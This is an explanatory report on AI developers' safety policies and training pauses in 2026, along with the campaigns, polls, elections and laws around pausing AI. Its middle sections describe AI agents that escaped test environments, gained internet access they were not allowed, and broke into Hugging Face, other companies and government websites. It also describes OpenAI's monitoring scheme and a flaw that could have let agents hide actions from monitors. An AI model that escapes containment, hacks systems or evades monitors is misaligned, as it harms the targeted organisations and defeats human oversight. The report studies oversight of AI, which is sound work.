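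In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. One was that tests had not clearly shown whether models crossed the thresholds. Anthropic's models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

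Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had turned their attention to competitiveness. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to act, but ambiguous test results made a poor argument for regulation. Finally, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels. RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

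The argument about competition is stronger for some dangers than for others. If terrorists can already use an unguarded model from one company, a second company would prevent little harm by pausing before it releases an equally capable one. But if the danger is that a model might escape human control, each additional model adds risk, so one company's pause reduces the risk even if nobody else stops. The company would still have to weigh this benefit against the influence and research it would lose by pausing. That loss is much harder to estimate, and the company has a commercial reason to overestimate it.

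### The argument over the rewrite

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that safety commitments from AI laboratories are worthless. Defenders can reply that Anthropic always said it would revise the policy, and that the October 2024 exception had already made the pledge conditional. But Williams and Freund write that many people understood the pledge as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

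Williams and Freund also disliked the loss of the pledge at first. They thought it had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. An actual pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, because a pause is expensive. A report in which the company admits a high risk but justifies a release is unlikely to have the same effect. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would weaken their promises without offering anything in exchange.

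They nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the pledge, they thought, it could have either paused and, on its own reasoning, fallen behind, or used the exception and gone ahead. Using the exception would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk, even when the models added a lot. They preferred the company to admit openly that it would not pause alone.

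The old pledge also gave Anthropic a strong commercial reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, since the finding could have forced it to stop. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic published a separate report on the model's risks anyway, so it was not simply trying to avoid scrutiny. But two weeks after the decision, its new policy replaced that threshold with the much higher one of doubling the pace of AI progress.

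Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Under that policy, the company also applied the level 3 safeguards without being sure that its model needed them. The threat of a pause evidently led Anthropic to adopt some safeguards sooner, which may have been more useful than a short pause. A roadmap without that threat may not work as well. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could at least have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

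### Who can hold a developer to its promise

All these promises leave the main decisions to the company that made them.

| Promise | What calls for a halt | Who decides | Allowance for rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A model's capabilities outrun the required safeguards | Anthropic | Only in an "extreme emergency" |
| Seoul, 2024 | The company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | Each company | None |
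| OpenAI, 2025 | Missing safeguards, before release or during development depending on the level | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal group | Requirements may loosen if a rival releases a high-risk system |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Missing safeguards may lead to a hold | Google DeepMind | Adoption may depend on other developers |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No strong safety argument, and either a clear lead or safer rivals | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Rivals' conduct determines whether there is a duty to delay |

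Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. They can publish their criticism but cannot stop a release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request further outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.

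The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. These rules matter more than the penalty for breaking the policy, because the company can rewrite a promise instead of breaking it. Even the Seoul commitments let each signatory raise its own thresholds. Anthropic's new policy allows the company to continue rather than pause when the absolute risk from the industry is high. That is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul, but the commitments didn't give anyone the job of ruling on such a conflict.

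Breaches have had few consequences so far. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its first policy in several small ways, such as finishing one set of tests three days late. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and changed some of the rules. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic meets these requirements through separate documents, so the laws probably do little to hold the company to its own policy.

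A developer's main loss is therefore to its reputation, which can matter to employees, customers and regulators. Anthropic's reputation suffered somewhat in February 2026, but the company kept the new terms. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in situations the policy did not cover. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the same two duties to delay and adds that in other cases the company "would strongly consider pausing", a promise that nobody outside Anthropic could show it had broken.

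## Pauses and withheld releases at AI developers since April 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training or held back a model. Most of these deferrals came after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had gone beyond what their developers allowed, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' systems. Each company decided for itself when it had fixed enough to continue.

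| What the company put off | In force | Trigger | What would end it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | Break-in at Hugging Face | Stronger containment and monitoring | None announced |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same break-in, and signs of "Critical" cyber abilities in a new model | More evidence that its models behaved as intended | None announced |
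| Anthropic: external cyber tests and some training | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Break-ins during tests | Anthropic's own judgement | None announced |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model gained internet access without permission | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards | None announced before the restart |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Risk of unauthorised behaviour | Meeting OpenAI's own standard | None announced |
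| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | No single incident | Enough progress on safety, as Anthropic judges it | Evaluators inside the company since October |

### Restricted access in April and June

In April Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with strong safeguards, as *AI 172 The First Fable* reported. Anthropic then temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and to another new model, Mythos 5, with the US government involved in the decision. By the autumn Anthropic was releasing updates to both the Mythos and Fable models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

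Anthropic could cut off access because customers use its models over the internet without receiving a copy. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, cannot take them back.

### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models had escaped from a controlled test environment and also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

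KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases at other companies by date. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse model broke into another company during a test. On 18 September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal had made inquiries. Outsiders might otherwise never have heard of the Google incidents.

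### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It resumed a more limited version of this work fairly quickly. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. A model that practises with real tools can cause damage long before any customer uses it.

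On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber abilities. OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards at that level even during development. The company paused many Astra tasks until it could move them to more secure systems, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

This was probably the closest any developer had come to carrying out the conditional pause described in its framework, though it was partial because some Astra training met the new requirements and continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also decided the framework was too narrow and began rewriting it.

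The public learned of the pause on 18 August from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described the two weeks in the past tense. The largest run would start once smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models were aligned, meaning they behaved as intended and accepted human oversight. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not judge on 28 August whether it had met its condition.

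The same post describes a new monitoring system. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Monitoring continues to use this extra computing power after a pause ends.

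Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, so halting the external tests removed an immediate danger. It presumably also meant that outside experts learned less about what the models could do.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

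On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that, in the Hugging Face incident, a large group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take control of computers across the entire internet.

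Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 researchers could study deception and unauthorised behaviour directly in the models they had. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

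His plan had three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government support for this, because some forms of cooperation are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

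Anthropic committed only to the first step. Having evaluators there did not change the company's pace, but it would make a later promise to slow down easier to check. OpenAI soon promised a similar scheme. In late September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

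### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training and testing of its most capable models. That week it also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

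On 28 September, while the pause was in force, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This concern differed from the one in 2019, when OpenAI delayed GPT-2 because people might misuse it. The timing was awkward because OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the next day.

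During the pause, OpenAI disconnected its frontier training from the internet and had teams of agents look for ways out of the new environment. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Some reports, such as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the incident to 2 September, which is probably a misprint for 20 September, the date that fits OpenAI's 11-day count.

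### What outsiders could have known in October

OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For the previous 22 days, the public had only the September statement, which fit either a continuing pause or a restart. Anyone who took the company's silence to mean training was still paused would have thought the pause lasted 33 days, three times its true length.

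OpenAI does not seem to have promised to announce a restart, so it probably broke no promise. But a competitor that had paused its own training on the condition that OpenAI's stayed on hold could have lost three weeks before learning of the restart. Employees knew, and one of them might have told a journalist, but a rival government could hardly base its own pause on the hope of a leak.

Outsiders had some independent evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, but not about the pause. On 22 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. They had found the weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, and one could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR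 and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI's account is somewhat credible because the company reported embarrassing results. Its test agents had escaped from supposedly isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it knew of no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This claim is fairly modest, and outsiders still had only OpenAI's word that the repairs were good enough to justify restarting.

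### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to six people from METR. They received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic told its staff they could talk to the six much as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built.

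METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can remove information only in narrow, predefined categories, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators in two lower tiers have less access. In the lowest, groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator.

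Evaluators with this kind of access could probably tell within days whether a large training run had stopped. If OpenAI had had such evaluators in October, and they had been free to report what they saw, the public might not have had to wait 22 days.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that METR could not do the job because it had too few staff, some of them had close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic could take away any authority it had. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove those officials.

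METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models. This partly addresses the concern about money, but not the one about personal ties. METR's freedom to publish is a better answer to the objection about authority. If Anthropic expelled the evaluators, METR could say so publicly, and the company would have to explain itself to its critics and investors. That discourages Anthropic from revoking access, but it gives METR no power to stop a training run.

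METR's first detailed study of Anthropic's pace shows how much a company can still withhold. In the study, which was separate from the embedded scheme and began earlier, METR examined internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the work. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's staff disagreed about some of this, and that progress on messier tasks may have been slower.

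METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this study, Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, but METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said in a reply that publishing the causes of Anthropic's AI R&D speedup could help others go faster too (reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

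His reason is serious, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help every competitor. But the public then has to trust METR's reading of evidence that nobody else can examine, though that is still better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully kept its promise about evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he praises both for letting evaluators in, but writes that companies with trade secrets to protect find it expensive and annoying to give evaluators real employee-like access.

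### Anthropic's delay of November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Pretraining is the first stage of training, so this delay came much earlier in a model's development than the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one of them.

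Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reported that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

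To address recursive self-improvement, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. If a new model arrived every 120 days and work on its successor could not begin until the wait was over, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent. Amodei suggested that the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would lengthen it by 50 to 75 per cent. The real effects would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

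Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, and he believed careful companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong.

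### Costly restraint or short repairs

Amodei argued that six weeks was a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months. On those figures, a company that fell behind by the full six weeks would lose 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. OpenAI also said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Both companies stopped some work during training, when outsiders would have had trouble noticing if they had carried on.

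Investors did not treat Anthropic's delay as very expensive. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and they rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence, since unconfirmed rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend. But if a delay raises a company's share price, even a company that cares little about safety has a reason to announce one.

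Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. A company whose new computers had arrived late could announce the same delay and say the reason was caution. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but the evaluators could make the delay more convincing by reporting whether the data, staff and computers were ready.

The delays are also short compared with the acceleration METR found. If a company works twice as fast as it did a year earlier but stops completely for six weeks, it still makes about 1.8 times as much progress as in the previous year (46/52 × 2). Anthropic delayed only one stage of work on one model. That may give safety researchers useful time, but it probably will not return the company to its earlier pace.

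It is also unclear how voluntary the delay was. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on her colleagues' report, that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. If she is right, the policy might have required a delay, depending on how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic was, which is also a judgement Anthropic makes itself.

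OpenAI's pauses look most like repairs, since each followed an accident and ended after the company had strengthened its defences. Pausing for repairs is not a fault in itself, as the biologists of 1974 also used their moratorium to work on safeguards. But the biologists agreed together on the terms for resuming. OpenAI set its own terms and did not say that it had restarted until three weeks later.

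The pauses are therefore good evidence that a developer will stop for a few weeks when its own systems have failed and it knows what to repair, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year over a danger it did not know how to fix, especially if a competitor was catching up. Anthropic's decision in January will be a slightly harder test, because an extension would mean admitting that six weeks of extra work had not been enough.

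## Campaigns, opinion and law on pausing AI, 2023–2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and restart work. Many people outside those companies, and some inside, want others to have a say in those decisions. Their requests range from studying how a halt might work to halting for six months. American voters broadly agree that AI is moving too fast, but most also want the US to stay ahead of China.

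### What the open letters asked for

The best-known request for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, which was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". During the halt, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not act quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter did not explain how to tell whether an unfinished model was more powerful than GPT-4, or who would check.

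More than 31,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed the letter. Six months later Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop companies from working on more powerful models. He said the companies were locked in a "race to the bottom".

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". As with mirror life, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to go ahead. A mirror bacterium would be easy to recognise, but developers could reach superintelligence through a series of models that each improve slightly on the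 one before. The statement does not specify where in that series they should stop, or who would judge whether the public had agreed. The institute's website has shown 71,390 signatures on one page and 134,015 on another, without explaining the difference.

The third letter came from the companies' own staff. In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the total as 1,224. A copy of the first day's list, in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267,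 nearly a quarter, signed anonymously.

This letter asks for much less than the others. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause later, with a neutral party checking that every company had slowed down, rather than a pause now. This addresses a weakness of the 2023 letter, which asked for a verifiable pause when nobody had a way to verify one.

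The protest group PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models until developers can show that the models are safe. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London.

Some legislators have also sought a pause or slowdown. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres, which would limit the computing power available for AI without stopping any particular model. On 3 September 2026 the sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that coordinated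 pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They also wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, so they evidently did not think their own laws could slow it enough.

### The case against a pause

President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and says the United States must keep its lead over China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important, according to Reuters reports quoted in Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026).

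This is a strong argument against a long American pause that China does not join, since even Amodei thinks the American lead is at most a year. It is weaker against what most campaigners have asked for, because the 2023 letter called for every important developer to stop and the employees' letter calls for an international effort. Opponents can reply that Beijing has shown little interest in a joint pause. It is also uncertain how much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing alone. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training on the output of American models. If they are right, an American pause would slow Chinese developers somewhat too.

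The administration has been less hostile to deferral in practice than in its speeches. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. The government imposed these deferrals but explained little about the rules it was applying.

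### Money and the elections of November 2026

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter oversight. Its fundraising arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

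NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the fullest account of the results. Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Leading the Future's higher success rate, 85 per cent against 59 per cent, is weak evidence of voters' views on AI because it supported many candidates in safe seats.

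In individual races, heavy spending did not ensure a win. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. After his defeat, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two committees on the industry's side spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

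Both networks also avoided most of the close contests in November. An analysis by The Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept thought they had held back once they saw how unpopular AI and data centres had become.

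Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's, both won seats in the House, where Democrats took the majority. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. The two networks were fighting over regulation, and neither campaigned for a pause. HR NEWS notes that voters did not yet rank AI among their most important issues. The elections gave critics of the industry more power in Congress but did not show that voters wanted development to stop.

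### How the wording of polls matters

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Sixty-four per cent answered "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans chose "too fast" (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026). The question did not mention China or any drawback of slowing down.

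A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful AI development, to manage risks to the United States, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. Respondents were not told that being careful might mean falling behind, so they could choose it and still expect the United States to stay ahead. The result therefore does not clearly show that voters reject the race.

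CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents wanted AI to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop completely. Most also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China.

Support therefore falls sharply when the choice changes from slowing down to stopping. None of these questions covered a temporary pause, which is somewhere between the two, or whether the United States should pause if China carried on, which is the decision a president might face. Campaigners overstate the evidence when they cite the 64 per cent as support for a pause, as do opponents when they treat the wish to beat China as support for going as fast as possible.

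The public worries about more than extinction from AI. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 per cent saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, while 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs and 73 per cent feared that it would hack secure computers, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

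### Whether China is stirring up opposition

Several American politicians and investors say China is behind the opposition to data centres. The best published evidence for this is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users posed as Americans and produced comments and cartoons blaming data centres for high electricity bills. OpenAI thought the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response, and it saw no sign that they had spread beyond the group's own accounts on X.

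In August, X said that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts and that about 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy. This suggests that the subject was not a priority for whoever ran the accounts. OpenAI and X's owner, Elon Musk, both depend on data centres and have an interest in discrediting opponents of data centres, which makes the small size of the campaigns they reported more significant.

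Other claims go further with less support. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, said Chinese accounts were financing a resistance fund of hundreds of millions of dollars. The Insider, a Russian news site, citing The Washington Post, reported that his team could point to only tens of thousands of dollars of possible foreign money in public records. One of the groups he accused had an income of about $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in earlier years, according to KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign influence online, told the broadcaster NPR, "We haven't found much".

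The most detailed allegation concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing groups in the United States. Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which lobbies for the cryptocurrency industry, told a House subcommittee in September that groups in Singham's network had worked on 21 local campaigns in 14 states. He said these campaigns had helped delay or shrink about $23.6 billion of proposed investment, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout*.

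Even if those figures are right, they include every project where one of the groups took part, including any that local residents would have blocked anyway. Lyman agreed that Americans had real concerns about data centres. The blogger Andy Masley reviewed the evidence in August and found most of it weak, though he accepted that groups in the network had helped to block data centres in one or two places (Masley 2026, *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*).

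Opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Masley cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which voters divided equally over a nearby data centre in August 2025, but 71 per cent opposed one by the following May. Rising electricity prices and visible building sites reached far more people than the few hundred ignored posts from the Chinese accounts active during those months. As with the neutron bomb, a foreign government's supporters seem to have joined an argument that Americans had already started, though this time they made much less effort and had almost no audience. These investigations were about data centres, and none produced evidence that foreign money paid for the open letters calling for a pause.

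Some of the covert messaging came from the other side. In May 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, had secretly paid for messages that praised AI and warned about China. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) repeated the story in an openly pleased tone.

### Whether companies want restraint for their rivals

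Chinese officials make the opposite accusation, that American companies call for a slowdown to hold China back. After Amodei's essay of 12 September, China's foreign ministry accused American AI executives of spreading "threat" narratives and provoking confrontation. The Insider reported that the newspaper Global Times called his proposal part of a "Cold War playbook". Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst quoted by Sputnik, predicted that no company would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running."

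Part of this is on the record. Amodei urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to act against distillation, and he has said he wants democracies to stay ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably read his essay as a plan for China to slow down much more than the United States. The claim that safety is only a pretext is harder to support. Anthropic postponed a training run in November, which Ma's theory would not predict, although a six-week delay is too short to refute it.

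Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter asking others to stop training larger models. A six-month pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up. That gave him a motive, but it doesn't show that he acted on it, and he gained nothing because nobody paused. Anthropic's donations to Public First raise a similar question, because a large company can meet strict rules more easily than a small competitor can. The best way to guard against self-interested calls for restraint is to check whether the proposed terms would also bind the company proposing them.

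### What authorities can order

The European Union has the clearest legal power to take an AI model off the market. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

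These powers mainly affect release. The Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and it does not list an order to stop training among its measures. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it in California. The Commission's voluntary code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to use independent outside evaluators in most cases. The final judgement still rests with the company, and Meta refused to sign.

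American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require independent audits or let officials halt a model. Wiener's earlier bill would have required developers to have annual audits and be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

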